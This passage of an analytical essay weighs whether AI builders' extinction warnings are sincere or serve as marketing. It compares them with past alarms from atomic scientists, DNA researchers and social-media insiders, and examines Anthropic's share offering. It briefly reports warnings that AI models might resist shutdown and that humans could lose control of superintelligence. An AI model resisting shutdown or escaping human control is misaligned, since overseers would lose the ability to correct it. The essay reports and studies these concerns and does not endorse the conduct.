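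Within days, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about one million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, which others had made before. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, and 77% of respondents in one survey worried about higher electricity prices. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his view.

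Colleagues who had kept their jobs then supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The first reading is understandable, because Hubinger was telling prospective shareholders that his employer cannot yet control what it is trying to build.

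That same week Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods. Coxon had left the industry over roughly the same fear. A resignation may be better evidence of belief than a new appointment, because the person gives up more, but taking the job does not show that Christiano believes any less.

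Politicians responded to a former employee's post within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had shared a stage with Hinton at Georgetown University the previous November, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Cohen's account, politicians take up an alarm that the press has already spread, but here they responded to the post itself.

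| Speaker | Position | Stake | Request | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer, formerly at Google | His reputation; an advisory role at CuspAI | Public pressure on politicians; a ban on superintelligence (2025) | A part-time post |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer and university professor | His reputation and advisory roles | A six-month pause (2023); a ban on superintelligence (2025) | The esteem of some colleagues |
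| Elon Musk | Head of xAI from July 2023 | A new rival to OpenAI | A six-month pause (2023) | None apparent |
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Laboratory heads | Their companies | In the 2023 statement, only that the risk be a global priority | None apparent |
| OpenAI, through its executives' post | Company | Its lead and its freedom to operate | Cooperation, research, an international body | None apparent |
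| Center for AI Safety and Future of Life Institute | Advocacy groups | Donations and influence | Priority for extinction risk; a pause; a ban | None apparent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Departing OpenAI employee | About $1.7 million in equity | Protection for employees who warn | His job; he accepted the loss of his equity but kept it |
| Jan Leike | Departing OpenAI employee | A senior post | More weight on safety at OpenAI | That post, though he soon joined Anthropic |
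| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Serving employees and company leaders | Salaries and, in most cases, shares | Government support for tools to pace development | None apparent |
| Jacob Coxon | Departing Anthropic employee | Equity shortly before a share sale | An end to the gamble he accused both companies of taking | His job and, according to NDTV, unvested equity |
| Evan Hubinger | Serving Anthropic employee | His job and his standing there | None; he backed Coxon's account | None apparent |

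## Earlier scientists and insiders who warned about their own work

Scientists and technology designers warned about their own work before AI researchers did. In 1945 scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to stop the United States from dropping it on a Japanese city without warning. In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice DNA asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of their splicing experiments. In the 2010s former technology designers began to campaign against social media. Scholars of panic based their theories mostly on other cases, such as panics over seaside fights, comic books and missing children, so they had little reason to ask what happens when the people who built something are the first to raise the alarm.

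### The atomic scientists

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Its scientists had to prove that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and work out how to produce plutonium. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), the main work then moved elsewhere, which gave the Chicago group more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos had.

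On 11 June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not make itself safe by staying ahead in nuclear weapons. British, French and Russian scientists already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most. The Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had its own uranium. American industry could build more bombs than any other country's, but a bigger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack on American cities and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first.

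The remaining option was an international agreement, and they thought that a sudden attack on Japan would destroy the trust it needed. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race was coming, the United States should delay its start by keeping other countries unsure that the bomb worked.

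Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Sixty-nine colleagues also signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, junior chemists and a technician. Szilard's draft of 3 July, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, had gone further and opposed any use of the bomb in that phase of the war. Neither the petition nor the committee's earlier effort worked. Truman's advisers had already looked at the question again on 21 June and still saw no alternative to using the bomb.

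The scientists who warned about the bomb had nothing to sell, because the Army owned it. They did have a professional interest in the future of nuclear research, since they hoped the wartime plants would go on to produce power and radioactive materials. Speaking up brought them official suspicion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard, and Mitchell adds that the FBI was already following Szilard. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online with the signers' job titles, took most of the titles from two lists in the same archive file. Officials had sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases noted when their employment ended. Dannen concludes that the lists were used for retaliation. His inference is plausible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

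The scientists' forecasts have held up fairly well. Franck's committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The committee underestimated the weapon itself, thinking that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, produced about that much. It also wrote that the bomb was a million times more destructive than Germany's rocket bomb, and a military censor changed "million" to "thousand". A V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so the right figure was around 15,000 to 20,000. Writers on threat inflation would expect the official to exaggerate and the scientists to understate, but here the reverse happened.

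An earlier warning from the same circle has held up less well. Szilard helped bring about Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible, and both men feared that Germany would build them first. Franck and colleagues later called that fear the main reason American scientists had pushed for the bomb, and admitted that the Germans had apparently not got as far. Some of these scientists therefore overestimated Germany's progress but later judged the consequences of their own bomb quite well. The 1939 warning fits theories of panic easily because it concerned a threat from somebody else.

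The Franck Report and the petition could not have started a public panic in 1945, because both were secret. Scientists took the warning to the public after the war. In December 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had signed Szilard's petition, designed its Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover in 1947. By then some of the bomb's makers had become moral entrepreneurs in the ordinary sense and had a magazine to sustain.

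Nobody has fought a nuclear war since, so people can still argue about how large the danger was. Sixty years after the report, Vaynman (2005) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that its questions about controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race were still unresolved.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg became the best-known of these researchers to warn about the work, but he first heard the concern from a less famous scientist. In 1971 he was preparing to combine genes from a bacterium with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, Robert Pollack,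 a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was indignant, but he gave up the idea of putting SV40 into *E. coli*.

Berg's team made the first hybrid DNA in 1972 by a slow, fiddly method. A year later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier one. Researchers began to phone Berg for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a caller would describe "some kind of horror experiment", and Berg would ask whether the caller had thought about it and find that he hadn't.

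In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), later known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They wrote that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile research from ever happening. Berg later told *Discover* that the group hadn't known whether there was any danger.

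Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when the organisers brought researchers together at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and weapons at the start so that people would concentrate on accidents. On the final night, lawyers reminded the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience".

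Almost everyone then agreed that most of the research could resume under precautions. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that only Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg disagreed, because they objected to regulating risks that nobody could measure. In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The lowest level required only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest required researchers to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

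In Cohen's sequence, experts arrive after the press and the politicians, but this time they came first and soon lost control of the alarm. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether Harvard's planned laboratory was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream", and the city council imposed its own moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, including one with fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms, but none became law. Besides the delay to their research, the main burden on the scientists who had raised the alarm was having to defend their work. Berg travelled around the country to defend experiments he had been among the first to question. In 1977 he called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked whether he would do it again, he declined to say.

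Watson turned against the moratorium early. He felt like a "jackass" for having signed the letter, and in 1977 he called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces his campaign against regulation to 1975. Berg took longer. In February 1978 he drafted a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm, but he never published it because the political pressure was already fading. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all the experiments to the lowest level of concern.

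The organisers eventually conceded that they had overestimated the danger. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the field overwhelmingly believed the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. Researchers had by then done millions of experiments without incident. Precautions can't explain this record, as they perhaps can for Y2K, because most of those experiments were no longer regulated and some were being done in schools.

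Still, the Berg letter's signatories said they did not know whether bacteria would escape and kill people, and they asked for time to find out. Berg and Singer think the seven-month pause was a sensible response to ignorance, even though the danger turned out to be negligible, and add that public discussion helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws. Baltimore has said that things would have been much worse without the pause. Watson would presumably reply that the letter provoked the political fight. I find it hard to see how anyone could settle that, since it depends on what the public would have done if the scientists had kept quiet.

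### The social-media insiders

Tristan Harris is the most famous of the technology workers who turned against social media, but he is a borderline case of a maker warning about his own work. He pushed for more ethical design at Google and did not create any of the major social networks. His colleague Aza Raskin is a clearer case, since he designed infinite scroll, the feature that loads more posts when a reader reaches the bottom of a page. Another is Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that the site's creators had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology.

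Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which urges companies to stop designing products to capture attention. Both were heavily involved in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Vinsel accused its makers of exaggerating the platforms' power over their users. Harris gave up a six-figure salary at Google but gained a public career, and in 2023 he attended a Senate meeting on AI with Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

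The sharpest attack on Harris is a Daily Beast opinion piece, *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), and some of its examples are damaging. While still at Google, Harris told colleagues that reading one email makes the liver release glucose and cholesterol into the blood. In 2023 he and Raskin told an audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction. The journalist Kara Swisher pointed out that the figure came from about 150 answers to a single survey question, and Harris advised her not to trust one survey. Weeks later he co-wrote a *New York Times* article that relied on the same figure.

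These examples show that Harris is careless with evidence, but not that social media is harmless. Researchers still disagree about how much it hurts teenagers. The critics' two complaints also need separate answers. The insiders could have been right to worry about the technology even if they overstated its power, because a feed that is much worse at controlling people than its designers claim may still make them lose sleep or expose some of them to bullying.

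None of them was running a social network when they spoke, but some had books to sell. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, wrote one about the company's "catastrophe". According to The Daily Beast, Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents, predicted 10 million deaths from social media while promoting her own book. The interest-group theory can explain this, because an author can fully believe a warning and also earn money from it. Harris, McNamee and Haugen all signed the AI pause letter in March 2023.

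### How often the makers were right

| | Atomic scientists | DNA researchers | Social-media insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they had made | Plutonium production and the science behind the bomb | Methods for joining and copying DNA | Interface features; in Parker's case, an early social network |
| What they asked for | A demonstration, surrender terms, international control | A pause on two types of experiment, then containment | Less manipulative design |
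| What it cost them | Surveillance and official hostility | Delayed research and years of political conflict | Salaries, offset by fame |
| Anything to sell | No | A patent application by two signatories | Books, a film and talks |
| The danger in hindsight | An arms race, much as they predicted, but no nuclear war | Negligible for the experiments in question | Disputed |

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. His CSIS piece, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he regards as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. The failed alarms he lists, about things like famine, overpopulation and peak oil, came from people who were not warning about something they had built. Nuclear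 weapons are the only case on his list where the makers raised the alarm. That is only one case, and the DNA researchers' warning would support his view.

Three famous episodes are far too few to establish a success rate. They also leave out warnings that were forgotten because an employer ignored them or engineers quietly fixed the fault. But we can compare what the warners knew. Franck's committee did best on questions close to its members' expertise, such as how soon foreign physicists would catch up. The DNA researchers knew how to splice genes, but the danger depended on how altered bacteria would behave in a human gut, and many of them knew little more about that than laypeople did. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, notes that most molecular biologists weren't interested in classical bacteriology and that many had only rudimentary training in handling germs.

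This makes me doubt that people can judge a technology's dangers just because they built it. Hinton knows how neural networks learn, but his expertise covers less well whether future systems would seek power and whether governments could stop them. It would be just as hasty to infer from the DNA case that he is wrong. Biologists could test their fears one contained experiment at a time, and the results reassured them, but nobody can test the risk of human extinction that way.

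### Whether any of the warners was selling the thing

Among these warners, the DNA researchers came closest to a commercial conflict. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Cohen and Boyer were already seeking a patent. Cohen disclosed the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared, and the university applied for the patent that November, during the moratorium. Robert Helling, a co-author who thought he should count as an inventor, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but by Helling's account, Cohen refused to discuss it.

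At least one signatory of a famous warning, Boyer, later made a business of the technology he had warned about. In April 1976 he founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. When the company went public in October 1980, its shares immediately doubled in value.

The warning was still a poor advertisement. A few weeks earlier, a *New York Times* article had given gene splicing good publicity by reporting that bacteria might make insulin, without mentioning biohazards. Yi describes the patent as an embarrassment to the people behind the warning. Stanford staff worried about how it looked to apply for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow", and Berg feared that news of it would derail the safety talks. When colleagues attacked the patent in 1976, Cohen replied that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow the safety guidelines. That is evidence that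 the alarm had a commercial benefit, but it doesn't show that he signed the letter to get it. He also said that he would not profit personally.

Boyer signed before he had a company, whereas Altman and Amodei were already running theirs when they signed the extinction statement. The scientists of 1945 and 1974 are more useful for comparison with Hinton and Bengio than with these two executives. They show that researchers with no product to promote can sincerely fear their own work, but we can't assume the same of a chief executive who has one.

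At least one sitting chief executive outside these three cases has warned about his own product. In July 2021 Jacek Olczak, the head of Philip Morris International, urged the British government to ban cigarettes within a decade, although his company was still selling Marlboro. Doctors had established the danger long before, so he did not start the alarm. His company was also investing heavily in heated tobacco, which it could sell as a replacement. A laboratory head who warns about AI in general while presenting his own systems as safer would have a similar incentive, whether or not he believed the warning.

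## The criti-hype argument: warnings as advertising

Critics accuse AI companies of promoting their product by warning that it is dangerous. On this view, a chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone is also telling investors and customers that he makes the most powerful technology in history. Jacek Olczak, by contrast, could attack cigarettes because his company had something else to sell to smokers. Critics of the AI companies often call the warnings criti-hype, although Lee Vinsel coined the word for a different group.

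### What Vinsel meant

Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, explained the idea in a 2021 essay called "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He argued that many critics of technology companies accept what a company claims about its product and only add that the result will be terrible. One of his main examples was Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Internet companies tell advertisers that personal data lets them predict and shape what people do, and Zuboff treats this ability as largely real and as a threat to human freedom. In the film *The Social Dilemma*, an actor even plays the algorithm, working at a control desk to steer a teenage boy through his phone.

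Vinsel doubted that the companies could steer people nearly that well. If he was right, their fiercest critics were advertising for them. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, makes a similar point, which Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Doctorow argues that critics who denounce the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors" are helping him sell it.

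Vinsel's complaint is about evidence, so other people can check it. Economists can measure how much targeted advertising changes what people buy, and readers can follow a critic's footnotes to see whether they lead back to a company's own boasts. The critic's motives don't matter much. The complaint applies to Zuboff even though she gains nothing when Facebook sells an advertisement and nobody thinks she wants to help it do so.

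### How the companies became the target

After ChatGPT appeared, people began to apply the word "criti-hype" to talk about AI. At first it kept its old meaning, as in an article reposted by the blog quotesjournal (2023). But the page for a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel introduces the idea with the example of machines firing all the nuclear weapons, and remarks that people tell you such things "when they're selling something". House of Ethics, a website on technology ethics, turns the accusation on the people who make AI, applying the word to Hinton's warnings and to the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement.

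Vinsel himself seems to have stayed focused on researchers. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, NEPC's summary of an essay he wrote in 2024, he was still criticizing progressive academics for studying the latest "emerging" technologies when older ones were already hurting people.

The accusation changes when it is aimed at builders instead of critics. Vinsel's critic was gullible and relied on the company for information. Hinton knows neural networks from his own research, and a laboratory head can't be taken in by his own company's claims in the way an outsider can. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that laboratory staff also work with new models weeks before the public does and see early data on later ones. If a builder's warning is hype, the fault has to lie in the builder's motives or in the rewards for making it, and both are harder to check than a critic's sources.

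Calling a claim criti-hype also assumes that it is inflated. Vinsel had to argue for that in the case of social media. Someone who calls Hinton's warning criti-hype assumes, without showing it, that AI is less dangerous than he says.

Vinsel's original meaning still applies to people who repeat the builders' warnings without checking them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. If the claim turns out to be exaggerated, she is a better example of criti-hype than Altman.

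### The argument in premises

The argument that the warnings are advertising runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
2. People who believe in that power become more willing to invest in AI companies, buy from them or work for them.
3. The builders warn *because* of these benefits, or the benefits reward them for warning whatever their reasons.

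The third premise contains two theories. In the deliberate version, a company raises alarm to sell its products. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, took this view of the 2023 statement, calling it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In the functional version, the warnings help the companies even if nobody planned it and every speaker is frightened and honest.

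The deliberate version resembles Goode and Ben-Yehuda's elite-engineered theory, but it fits that theory only if the companies know they are exaggerating. A firm that sells burglar alarms can advertise with burglary figures it believes. A laboratory might likewise decide that its honest fears make good publicity. Such marketing would be deliberate but not deceitful, so the elite-engineered theory would not cover it.

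Critics often shift between the two versions. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to men in a fight who shout "hold me back!" and called the statement a form of bluffing, which implies deliberate deception. Yet when asked for a short verdict for Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, he replied, "They mean well. Most of them."

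Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, comes closer to a pure functional argument in a 2023 essay for Undark. He knew many of the people who had signed the statement, counted some as friends and mentors, and thought most of them were genuinely worried, but he still asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He answered that doomsaying is "great marketing" and that talk of a distant catastrophe costs companies less than repairing the harm they do now.

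Calo also explains how the marketing would work. People who hear that AI could end the human species may not buy it for that reason, but they may start to worry that theirs will be the only business, government agency or school without it. Politicians may reason that China must not get such a powerful technology first. This mechanism is more believable than the idea that danger itself attracts people, because it only requires them to fear being left behind by others who will use AI anyway.

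Calo gives no figures for any of this. He says the benefits to the industry aren't hard to imagine, which is true but doesn't show that they exist. He also says that most signatories are sincere, but drifts towards the deliberate version of the argument near the end, when he complains about "pretending that AI poses an existential threat". He argues that the risk is low because he sees no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to a machine with hostile intentions. He may be right, but his point about marketing doesn't depend on it, because a true warning can also be good for business.

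*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the fullest list of supposed benefits: talk about existential risk makes a company's technology look sophisticated, helps it recruit by making the work sound important, and encourages investment. The paper adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners can therefore serve companies without intending to. This is the functional version of the argument again, and it would cover Hinton and Bengio as well as the laboratory heads.

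They support the list with little evidence, though. They cite an editorial in *Nature* for the claim about investment and nothing for the one about recruitment. Elsewhere in the paper, they list whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a question on which people disagree. They also advise both sides to test contentious claims empirically where they can, and this would be a good one to test first.

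### Danger and usefulness

The first premise is mostly right, since nobody can coherently say that a feeble technology might wipe out humanity. But the warnings are usually about future systems, not the ones customers are paying for now. Axios describes a public that finds AI modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while some of the people building it fear it could destroy civilisation. A manager who has tried a chatbot and found it mediocre may not change his mind because of a warning about its successors.

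Looking powerful is also different from looking useful. The worst scenarios involve machines that ignore instructions, and a company buying accounting software wants software that follows them. A warning about AI in general also promotes every company's product. The 2023 statement named no company, so if it made OpenAI look powerful, it did the same for Google. Such a warning is a poor way for one laboratory to beat another, though it could still help the whole industry raise money.

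### How ChatGPT became famous

The most detailed study of these claims is by Jascha Bareis of the University of Fribourg. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) reconstructs how chatbots became a sensation between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions of ChatGPT's; posts, blog entries and statements by 17 prominent figures, among them Altman, Musk, Hinton and Bengio; and 86 articles about chatbots selected from a search of the *New York Times*. He read this material closely for recurring metaphors and stories, and grouped what he found into four "building blocks" of hype.

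The first of the four has little to do with danger, because it is an ordinary sales pitch that hides an ordinary defect. OpenAI's landing page invited people to "Ask me anything!", as if ChatGPT were a store of knowledge, when it produced likely sequences of words and often got facts wrong. Bareis calls this strategic ignorance.

The second is fascination with the uncanny. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Musk wrote that it was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far away. In February 2023 Kevin Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told him to leave his wife. The third is a story about a battle between technology giants. Bareis found that the newspaper pushed this metaphor harder than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai of Google told the *Times* that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. This part of the story fits Cohen's account,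 since reporters made an event more dramatic.

The fourth building block is the choice between apocalypse and salvation. Bareis thinks the frenzy peaked with the pause letter and the extinction statement. In his view, they drew maximum attention to chatbots and pushed aside questions about who owns the models and the data. He notes that none of the companies then paused.

Bareis makes a good case that fear and excitement fed the same news coverage, but he doesn't show that fear sold anything. By his own account, ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, the month before the first of the two letters, so neither letter can explain its early success. Musk's remark came early enough to have helped a little. Bareis acknowledges that he did not look at investment or stock-market data, which a test of the second premise would need. Because he studied only statements about chatbots made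 during the boom, he can't compare them with statements from a quieter period or about a less exciting technology.

His definition of hype is also a problem for the apocalyptic part. He writes that hype promotes a "commendable" development whose value its promoters exaggerate. That describes Altman's February 2023 essay, in which he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history. The definition fits the extinction statement poorly, because the statement commends nothing and mentions no benefits.

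Bareis argues that people who spread hype don't care whether what they say is true, which is not exactly lying. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. It falls between the deliberate and functional versions. Someone who is indifferent to the truth doesn't privately know that the danger is small, so the elite-engineered theory would not apply, but he isn't honestly frightened either. Indifference may well describe some of the 17 figures, but it is harder to believe of Hinton, and Bareis offers no evidence about what any of them thought in private.

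He concludes that critics should ignore such speakers or attack their authority to speak, because arguing about whether their claims are plausible only gives them more attention. That may be sensible for an ordinary product launch, but if critics treated a claim that many people could die the same way, nobody would check whether it was true.

### Models too dangerous to release

If danger sells, a company can promote a product by announcing it and saying it is too dangerous to release. The best-known case came in February 2019, four years before the extinction statement, when OpenAI presented GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text it was given, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full version to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Anima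 Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of making the research harder to reproduce.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which showed that withholding the model could only delay its spread. In November OpenAI released the original and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

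During this period, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July. Supporters of the marketing reading can fairly point to the order of events. But the full model was a real advance over earlier ones, and Microsoft could judge it without relying on press coverage. The fears were also modest. Spammers did later use language models to fill websites with junk, so OpenAI had anticipated the kind of harm, though as far as anyone could tell that November, it had expected the harm too soon.

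OpenAI combined safety and business more openly in 2023, when it released GPT-4 and refused to explain how the model worked, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The article on quotesjournal notes that such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a model can do. Vinsel told its author that technology bubbles produce a lot of excitement and fear but are "bad information environments". The criti-hype argument is most persuasive when outsiders can't examine a model, because a company that calls the model dangerous is then also making a claim about the model's quality that they can't check.

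In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of fears about its hacking abilities. OpenAI had hardly anything to sell in 2019, so it lost little by delaying a release, whereas Anthropic was a large business that gave up customers by restricting its model. The restriction could also have made the model more desirable to the organisations that got access. Outsiders can tell a warning from a boast in such a case only if they can test the abilities that the company describes. If they confirm those abilities, the company told the truth, and it may also have gained good publicity.

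### What investors were buying

The second premise is the one that needs measurement. A researcher could show people two descriptions of the same AI product, one with a warning about extinction, and ask how capable the product sounds or what they would pay for it. A researcher could also check whether share prices move in the hours after a prominent warning. Calo, Bareis, and Bristow and colleagues do neither. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, reviewing popular arguments against AI's existential risk, remark that there is no evidence that such talk has raised investment. The share-price test also could not be used for either of the two companies that matter most here until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, when OpenAI had still not listed.

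That listing was the closest thing so far to a public test, because Anthropic had to describe the danger to the same people it was asking for money. In late September, Reuters obtained a draft of the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The draft warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft spent about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. It also cites Reuters' observation that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. The public version followed on 26 October.

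Investors bought the shares anyway, paying $83 on 18 November, above Anthropic's target range of $70 to $78. The shares closed their first day of trading 17% higher. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft, and was valued at about $1.5 trillion.

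Companies selling shares have to tell buyers what could go wrong, and DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) stresses that the warning is there because securities law requires it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists of risks are common. Lawyers insert such warnings to protect companies from lawsuits, which makes this one hard to read as advertising.

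Analysts who explained the demand pointed to growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, an increase of 1,300%, and Andrew Rocco of the research firm Zacks told WGCU that he had never seen a company grow so fast and be so dominant. Buyers' estimates before the sale also moved with financial news. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October, after the press had quoted the extinction warning, buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after share prices fell sharply on 5 November. Years of warnings could still have affected the price from the start, but anyone claiming this would have to separate their effect from that of revenue.

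At least one analyst thought the danger should put investors off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow, and that retail investors had "every reason to question that path" (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

The rest of the prospectus is more revealing because Anthropic had more choice about the wording. In their letter to shareholders, the founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). That is the first premise of the criti-hype argument, stated in a document meant to sell shares. Hindustan Times reports that the company also expects AI to change the economy more than electricity or the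 internet did. The prospectus presents danger and promise together, much as Calo would predict.

However, Anthropic seems to have played down the danger for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely and is worried about extinction, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the control of AI as a fairly ordinary engineering matter. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. If its executives believed that fear of extinction raised the share price, the filing was the place to use it. The simplest explanation for their restraint is that they, or their bankers, believed such fear would lower the price.

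Anthropic's early history gives the second premise better support. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI's dangers for years, led the first round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supported the Center for AI Safety, took part. So fear of AI helped at least one laboratory raise money, but some of the investors shared that fear. They were probably backing the people they trusted most with a dangerous technology, unlike the customers Calo describes, who hear about doom and think of profit.

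### Customers and staff

Anthropic uses safety to attract customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told *Fortune* in December 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. This pitch is closer to Olczak's heated tobacco or Thierer's vendors of age-verification software than to criti-hype, because Anthropic wants customers to think its models are less dangerous than its competitors'.

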